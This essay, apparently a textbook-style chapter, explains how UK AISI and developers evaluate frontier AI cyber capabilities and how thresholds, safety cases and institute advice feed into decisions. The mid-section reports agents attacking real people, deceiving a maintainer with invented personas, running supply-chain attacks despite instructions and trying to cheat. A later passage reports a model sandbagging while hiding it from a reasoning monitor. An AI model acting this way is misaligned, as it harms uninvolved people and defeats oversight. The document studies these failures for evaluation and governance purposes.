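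The last step is to put the finding into words. UK AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had gained access to them. Each qualification comes from an earlier choice. "At least" reflects the token limit, "weakly defended" reflects the tasks, and the condition about access reflects the threat model.

These qualifications are easy to lose. The five-hour figure in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, comes from the fastest of 12 runs on a later range, although the article gives a median of about 15 hours.

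Plain language can make a test result easier to understand, but it can also mislead. In December 2025 the British government announced in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI success on "apprentice-level" cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. That figure covers only the test tasks that the institute placed at that level. A minister can understand "apprentice-level" without technical knowledge, but could wrongly conclude that a model can do half of an apprentice's job.

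### What 3 out of 10 supports

Ten attempts is not many. With another ten, Mythos Preview might have succeeded twice or five times. A *confidence interval* gives the range of underlying success rates that fit reasonably well with the result, and the Wilson interval is a version that behaves well with small samples. For a success rate p in n attempts, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

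For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the observed success rate p is 0.3 and z²/n is about 0.384. The middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or 0.356, and the margin on each side is 0.248. So the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for that success rate is about 31% to 83%.

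These numbers easily support the claim that a model can complete the attack, because one genuine success would have been enough and the first version had three.

The earlier version's 3 successes in 10 attempts and the later version's 6 in 10 give only weak support to the claim that the later version is better at the task. Their confidence intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The later version probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

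Even if the true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, the stronger model would not necessarily be twice as dangerous, because the danger depends on the defenders, and The Last Ones had none. If an attacker can keep trying unnoticed and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97% with the weaker model and above 99.9% with the stronger one, so the two are almost equally useful. For an attacker who gets caught after one failure, the stronger model would double the chance of success.

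### What the simulation left out

UK AISI itself said that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would manage to attack a well-defended system, because The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and did not penalise a model for doing things that would set off an alarm. The confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs on this range, so even a thousand more runs would not have answered that question.

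UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Its machines have automated protection, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 is about 76% to 100%, so the improvement over Sol is much harder to attribute to chance than the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

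Zero Energy still had nobody watching the network or responding to the attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. A set-up error also started the models further inside the network than the institute intended.

Real networks can be weaker or stronger than the simulation. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team.

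Testing on real software avoids some of these problems. Irregular, a company that evaluates models, runs such tests without planting weaknesses in the software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

Sceptics make a different argument, recounted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage, but a weaker reason to ignore the score, because public models come with safeguards that the testers had switched off, and criminals may need time to learn to use a new tool.

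### How a doubling time is made and revised

A single test shows how a model performs on one date. To advise a government on how quickly to prepare, an institute also needs a trend. UK AISI tracks the trend in cyber capabilities by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The institute first works out how long each task in its narrow suite would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on the tasks and calculates each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, so it would succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Finally, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to find how long the horizon takes to double.

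In November 2025, the estimated doubling time for the time horizon was 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length emerged. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both curves, and UK AISI said it could not yet tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

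The estimate doesn't depend much on any single model. When UK AISI left out one model at a time from the data before Mythos Preview, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute calculated a similar figure for software tasks, 4.2 months, from the results of the research non-profit METR.

The starting date can matter more. Lyptus Research found that AI's offensive cyber skills have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

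The suite also has too few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so it is very hard to say where its limit is. The institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in this exercise, one-fortieth of what it allows for The Last Ones. It knows this understates what the models can do, but without the cap they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

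There is good evidence that these horizons have been doubling within months rather than years. But the curve is a poor basis for predicting the month a model will reach a given level, and UK AISI says it is not a prediction.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of these results concern *capability*, which is what a model can do when someone tells it to. They don't measure *propensity*, which is what a model tends to do without being told. A model that is capable of something harmful may rarely do it unprompted.

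UK AISI got some of its most striking evidence on propensity from a capability test that went wrong. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations.

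| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, the agent invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

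Dividing 9 by 43 gives 21%, which is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and UK AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

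The institute then designed a test to measure this behaviour and ran it entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out an attack.

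UK AISI also retested Mythos 5 to see whether it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Its rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry on with it. Confusion about what was real therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

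Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% can't be compared with Astra's 29.2%, because Anthropic's replays started partway through a run that had already gone badly. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary customer's agent will attack someone. The comparisons within each test are more informative, because each test put several models in much the same position and found large differences between them.

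### The risk to people outside the test

The July runs also put people at risk who had never agreed to take part. Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Agents tried to send people harmful files. One member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and used a secure, isolated environment.

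UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. It contained the incident within about an hour of a security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute calls the test a "controlled evaluation", which seems too favourable a description because the test reached people who were not part of it.

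The institute had also had a warning from an earlier task. A configuration mistake had made that task impossible to solve, and a model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own systems. The institute described this in its post on cheating, published on 21 July, four days before the activity began. It later accepted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

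Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during evaluations that an outside partner had built, although the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and monitoring that can block an agent while it works. It has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which made the test a little less realistic because a real attacker can download tools, but internet access would have put people outside the experiment at risk.

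### What can still make a finding wrong

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave better than usual or hide what they can do. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and who one of its operators was, despite efforts to prevent this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

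Institutes try to remove clues that a model is being tested, and they check transcripts for signs that it has noticed. UK AISI has also compared ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. More realistic simulations may help, but Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned that its real targets were simulated. A model that expects to be tested could do damage if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

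Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. UK AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and offered to pay outsiders for better agent software. In July 2026 it reported that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve. The institute therefore presents many of its scores as minimums. This is honest, but it doesn't give officials the maximum they would need to rule out a danger.

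Tasks also become too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. UK AISI responds by building harder ones, but that is slow. Its Zero Energy range took five months to build, slightly longer than the 4.7-month doubling time the institute had estimated in February. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, told the Guardian, as quoted by Engadget. The next version will test models from starting positions outside and inside the network.

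The last problem is too little time before a release. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and somebody then has to check for cheating. UK AISI has warned that pressure to move quickly may make this difficult. It has released software that helps people follow long transcripts and a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. It can also keep testing after a launch or when a developer supplies a newer version. The stronger Mythos Preview results in May came from a version it received after its April report, so a finding can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

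## How findings are tied to decisions: thresholds and safety cases

A finding doesn't determine what anyone should do about it, so developers and governments need devices such as thresholds and safety cases to connect findings to decisions. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a stated action should follow. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either can make decisions less arbitrary, but somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable when choosing a threshold and the action tied to it, or when deciding what counts as "safe enough".

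### Thresholds and who sets them

Thresholds usually take the form of an *if-then commitment*, in which the developer must put measure Y in place before doing Z if a model can do X. For example, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the developer must have safeguards against that use before releasing the model. It helps to make the commitment early, before the company has a finished product it is eager to sell.

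Developers mostly set thresholds themselves, in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies in an early version, reports that these policies set conditions for halting development and release if the company can't manage the risks. The companies may also change their policies as they learn more, which is sensible in such a young field but lets a company move a threshold that its next model is about to cross.

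OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, introduced in December 2023, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also minimize the risks sufficiently during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

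"Meaningful help" is too vague to test directly, so OpenAI also picks cutoff scores that suggest a model has crossed the line. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much judgement this takes in biology. On 322 questions about virology experiments, the company set the cutoff at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, and Astra scored about 56%. OpenAI found it difficult to choose a cutoff for a newer test on predicting how mutations change a protein's function. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, it settled on 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40, which would have counted as a sign of Critical capability if OpenAI had set the cutoff at 0.35.

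How a test is scored can matter as much as where the threshold is set. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra got 63% of the questions right but refused many others. Counting the refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI sensibly used the higher figure, but a company that counted only correct answers could have reported that its model was below the threshold.

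An AI safety institute can supply evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether the company's safeguards work. UK AISI has tested safeguards by trying to break the biological protections in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI described this work as an ongoing collaboration rather than a check for one launch. The results can show a company that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, but they don't give the institute a say in how strong those safeguards have to be.

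### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

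OpenAI had only preliminary results at that point, so it had to decide what to assume in the meantime. A developer that treats a threshold as uncrossed until a test proves otherwise can release a model more easily when its testing is poor. Treating the threshold as crossed until the developer can rule that out gives it a reason to test well, because poor testing then makes a release harder. However, this cautious rule will sometimes delay a safe model.

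OpenAI mostly followed the cautious rule. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model. Some of the best evidence came from the company's own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no hints. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to try the official release, and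 it broke into that after another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

Astra also got a perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI gave this result less weight because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unreported flaws.

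To choose a label based on these results, OpenAI also had to interpret "many" and "well-defended". Its experts described successful attacks on two heavily protected products. Irregular, the private evaluator, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could probably have used these findings to argue for staying at High, but it chose the stricter label.

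The company then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, and it had more reason to be lenient here. OpenAI said the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm in the same announcement that classified Astra as Critical, and it released the model two days later. In a test of attempts to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse, and four private testing companies found no way past the whole system serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But no measurement establishes that these safeguards together are sufficient, because that depends on how bad a successful attack would be and how much people would lose if OpenAI withheld the model.

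Caution had drawbacks for customers too. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's published explanation of the Critical decision relies on benchmarks, the company's own experts and Irregular, and does not cite a result from any AI safety institute. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra's capabilities, and UK AISI tested the model before release, so an institute may have influenced the decision privately.

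UK AISI's results appear in the parts of the system card on Astra's behaviour and how easily people can monitor it. They include the simulated supply-chain attacks that Astra carried out during security exercises. OpenAI found no attempts in its own test of similar behaviour. Both findings bear on whether Astra was safe to release, but in explaining why it judged the safeguards sufficient, OpenAI doesn't say how much weight, if any, it gave the institute's finding.

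### What a safety case adds

A model can stay below every threshold and still be dangerous if nobody has set a threshold for the danger it poses. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the whole system is safe for a particular use, and anything missing from the argument counts against it.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Aviation, railways and offshore engineering use them too. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

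A safety case has three parts: a *claim*, *evidence* and an *argument* linking the two. Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge can safely carry a 40-tonne lorry. The evidence might be a test in which a 60-tonne load did no damage. The argument explains why that test supports the claim, perhaps because the load sat on the weakest part of the bridge. People often leave the argument out because it seems obvious, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed.

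UK AISI has helped to adapt the safety case method to AI. Four of the seven people who wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), including Geoffrey Irving, worked at the institute. The others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The template is for an *inability argument*, the argument that a model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, built from a list of dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

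### The cyber template, step by step

The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues treat deciding what level of risk is acceptable as a question about values, a "normative exercise", and assume that somebody else has already answered it after considering the model's benefits. They avoid a numerical limit because nobody can yet measure a frontier model's total risk reliably enough to compare it with one.

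The developer then divides the overall risk into areas such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. To support this division, the developer must also claim that the list covers every major risk and that several small risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues work out the argument only for cyberattacks.

They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers know roughly what conventional attacks look like, so they can test for them. For novel attacks, developers have to show that they will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

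For conventional attacks, the developer next sets out the threat model. In the template's example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next category up. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

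The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the attack. The template has one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The developer has to show that the tasks resemble the real work and find out how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model. It also has to decide how to run the test, which could involve people using the model as a chatbot or an AI agent attempting the tasks with a little human supervision.

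Here is a small version with invented numbers, in which an AI agent attempts the tasks:

| Who attempts the tasks | Finding flaws (40 tasks) | Exploiting flaws (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert with internet search | 4 | 1 |
| Apprentice with internet search | 16 | 9 |
| AI agent, first test | 9 | 3 |
| AI agent, with better tools and more time | 21 | 8 |

The developer's argument holds after the first test, because the agent beats a non-expert but falls well short of an apprentice on both sets of tasks. If the tasks are realistic and the testers brought out the model's full ability, the model can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice. If the developer has also dealt with the other conventional attacks and the novel ones, it can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

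### How one weak link defeats the conclusion

Suppose another team repeats the test with better tools and more time, and gets the results in the last row. The agent finds 21 flaws, more than an apprentice finds. The first team's count was accurate, but its poor elicitation led to a false claim about the model's ability. Every claim above it in that branch loses its support, including the one about overall cyber risk. The argument still fails despite the good result on exploiting flaws, because the developer had claimed that the model was below apprentice level at both finding and exploiting them.

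The model might still be safe to release. The developer could argue that its safeguards would stop people from using the ability, but that is a different safety case and needs different evidence.

A developer can protect itself from this mistake by leaving a margin. If the limit had been 8 flaws instead of 16, the agent would have failed the first test and the weak elicitation would have done less damage. Choosing the size of the margin is another judgement about acceptable risk, because a wide margin will also hold back some harmless models.

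Poor elicitation is hard to rule out, as UK AISI found in its network-attack test. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until no known method seems likely to produce a large gain, and that independent reviewers read the records. Even then, a foreign government might have better training data than the testers.

The model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be able to do this. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to. Telling Astra to underperform lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When testers also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes,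 compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to the OpenAI system card. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But it means a developer now needs good evidence against sandbagging before it can rely on a low score.

Inability arguments also fail once a model gains the capability in question. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is incapable of serious cyberattacks after classifying it as Critical for that ability. It could still argue that Astra can't design new biological weapons, since Astra scored below all of OpenAI's Critical thresholds in that area.

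### Objections to safety cases

One objection to safety cases is that they are written to persuade. The developer usually wants to release the model, and it chooses the tasks, the evidence and the order in which to present them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly on. They propose that outsiders check the choice of tasks and that the developer be made to list *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

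This is a fairly good answer, since a critic can attack a specific claim much more easily than a general assurance that a model is safe. But the critic has to see the claims, and OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, partly because the full version could help attackers. An institute whose staff can handle secret material could read such a report in full, which would be useful even if the institute had no power to block a release.

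Another objection is that a developer can only argue about hazards it has thought of. Dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones logically covers every possibility, but it doesn't identify the novel attacks. During a hacking test, UK AISI discovered by accident that agents would deceive strangers. The reply is that developers should monitor for surprises and revise the case, as companies in other industries do. This works badly if the harm spreads faster than anyone can react, or if the developer has published the model for download and can't take it back. A company may also be reluctant to shut down a product that earns a lot of money. Goemans and colleagues think this incompleteness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases, and they don't claim to have solved it.

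Another problem is that the template treats each claim as simply true or false. Suppose the conclusion depends on eight claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 60%. The model may be safe even if one of the claims is false, but the safety case would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims, which would at least make this uncertainty visible, but nobody has a reliable way to choose the probabilities.

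The hardest objection to answer seems to be that nobody has the job of judging the finished case. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, but an AI developer that writes a safety case voluntarily can let its own leadership decide whether the argument is good enough. UK AISI could review the evidence, but ministers said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe. Defenders can reply that writing the case is still worthwhile because staff may find gaps in the argument as they write it. That is probably true of a careful company, though a careless one could cover the same gap with an unsupported claim. A legal requirement could create an outside judge, but somebody would still have to tell that judge how much risk to accept.

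The lack of a judge matters even more if developers need safety cases before a model is finished. The 2024 template is mainly for release decisions, although it predicts that safety cases will also help with training decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had put new safety and security requirements in place, and restarted it on the 28th. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

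An inability argument is harder to make at that stage because testers can measure only the current model, while the decision is about the model that further training will produce. The developer would have to predict how much more capable the model will become, or pause training repeatedly to test it. Each pause leaves expensive computers idle, so a company that judges its own case would have a strong reason to accept the first argument that looked good enough.

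## How institutes advise governments

Most AI safety institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model, but they can report their findings to ministers, who can pass laws, spend money or call the company's chief executive. Ministers may learn more from a private briefing, which can include details that a public report has to leave out, but outsiders can check a public report for mistakes.

### Routes into government

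Private briefings are the quickest way for institutes to advise governments. Testers can describe a weakness that a developer hasn't fixed yet, or offer a hunch that they wouldn't want to defend in print. But only the people in the room know what the testers said, so if a minister later claims that the experts support some policy, nobody else can check.

When DSIT announced UK AISI's first major public report in December 2025, it described Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This means she can explain a test result to the Prime Minister knowing how the testers got it, and correct him if he reads too much into it.

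But a prime minister who hears that models are getting better at hacking will naturally ask what he should do about it. An adviser is there to answer that question, while the institute says it leaves policy to others. Someone who holds both jobs has to switch between them in the same meeting, and outsiders can't tell which role a piece of advice came from. (Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and a new prime minister can choose new advisers.)

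UK AISI also advises the security agencies, working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Home Office. The agencies can correct the institute about what real attackers do, and the institute can correct them about what the models can do.

Sometimes this research comes after the decision. In February 2025, ministers announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making child sexual abuse images. Later that month, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked the institute's new criminal misuse team to study how to stop abusers from making such images with AI. The team's research could help to carry out the policy, but it can't have prompted it.

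The US has a more formal arrangement, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A nuclear weapons specialist from an Energy Department laboratory, for example, can help design a test and then take the result directly to colleagues who need it. The taskforce is better suited to narrow technical questions that clearly belong to one agency than to questions no single agency can answer, such as whether AI development should slow down. It also keeps the advice within the executive branch.

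Parliament has had more trouble getting advice. In 2026, Byrne's committee waited almost two months for the institute to propose a meeting. He wanted its evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and called the request "central" to that inquiry. An institute inside a government department works for ministers, while MPs often want its evidence to judge how well those ministers are doing. MPs' requests can therefore get low priority even when the institute has nothing to hide.

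### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's main public advice is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute reported that models had become more successful at "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, and that their success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

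The institute also found some improvement. Its experts found ways to reliably get around the biological safeguards of two models, but this took about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, which was released six months later.

The findings on society are mixed. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, larger models are more persuasive, and developers can make them even more so with extra training. The same changes tend to make the models less accurate. But in real-world settings, AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does. A minister might want a law on political chatbots after reading only the findings on persuasion, but decide to wait after reading the rest.

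The institute also had not detected any model deliberately underperforming during its test runs. That was reassuring in 2025, but the finding depended on how well the institute could detect underperformance. Yearly reports also go out of date quickly in this field. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on instruction and mostly hide it from a monitor.

The government said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", but stated in its official factsheet that the report would inform policy decisions. These statements are compatible because a finding can inform a decision without settling it. Ministers, unlike the institute's staff, also answer to voters for the decision.

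Peter Kyle made much the same point in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, when he renamed the institute in 2025. He said its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and called them scientists who study the most serious emerging risks.

UK AISI also has practical reasons not to recommend regulation publicly. It needs companies to share their models voluntarily, and they would have less reason to do so if every test ended with a call for regulation. Readers who oppose regulation can also accept the institute's figures more easily if they come without a demand for a new law. And ministers dislike having to refuse recommendations that their own staff have made in public. As calls for regulation have grown louder, the institute has been following what *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a delicate path.

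The line holds fairly well for the report's data, which a reader can accept while rejecting every policy that anyone bases on it. It holds less well for the choice of subjects. The institute reports on self-copying because somebody thinks losing control of AI is a serious possibility, and it leaves out bias because Kyle told it to. AI minister Kanishka Narayan also said in the DSIT announcement that the institute's scientific work would help "to raise standards across the sector", which requires some view of what companies ought to be doing.

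### The letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI in a letter dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees. He had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, so the private briefing became public within about a day.

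The letter is four pages long. Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) quoted only a few sentences of it, and the quotations below come from their reports.

Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that this accelerating trend meant the prospect of *recursive self-improvement* "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters story *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again, without people doing the work.

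They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. A lack of evidence that the techniques will work does not show that they will fail, but the institute has got past the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat.

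Burnham read the overall conclusion to the committee. The directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe that "on the current course" AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with "potentially significant consequences for harm".

That is a very cautious conclusion. "Could" is true whether the chance is 5% or 60%, and a prime minister would probably want to respond differently to each. A rough probability would have helped, even with a wide range around it. The directors might reply that nobody has a reliable way to calculate one, and that newspapers would print the number without the range. That's a reasonable worry, but without their estimate the Prime Minister has to make his own, and he knows much less about AI than they do.

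The conclusion compares how fast AI is advancing with how fast people's ability to oversee it is improving, and the institute can measure only the first well. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links Burnham's comments to UK AISI's research on cyber tasks, where the estimated doubling time fell from eight months to under five. This is good evidence that AI's ability to perform cyber tasks is growing quickly, but it doesn't directly show how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. No comparable curve exists for people's ability to oversee AI, so the comparison depends heavily on the directors' judgement. That judgement is valuable because few people outside the companies have seen more of these models, but it isn't a measurement like those in the Trends Report.

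None of the sentences that Reuters and AP quoted recommends a policy. The phrase "on the current course" comes closest, because it implies that somebody could change course, but it leaves open who should do so and how.

Some reports of the conclusion made it sound more certain. Burnham kept the words "highly uncertain" when he quoted it, but AP reported that the institute believes this, "though is not certain", in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Someone who is "not certain" might still be 90% sure, which is presumably far more confident than "highly uncertain" implies. ITPro's paraphrase expresses uncertainty only with the word "could".

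### What Burnham added

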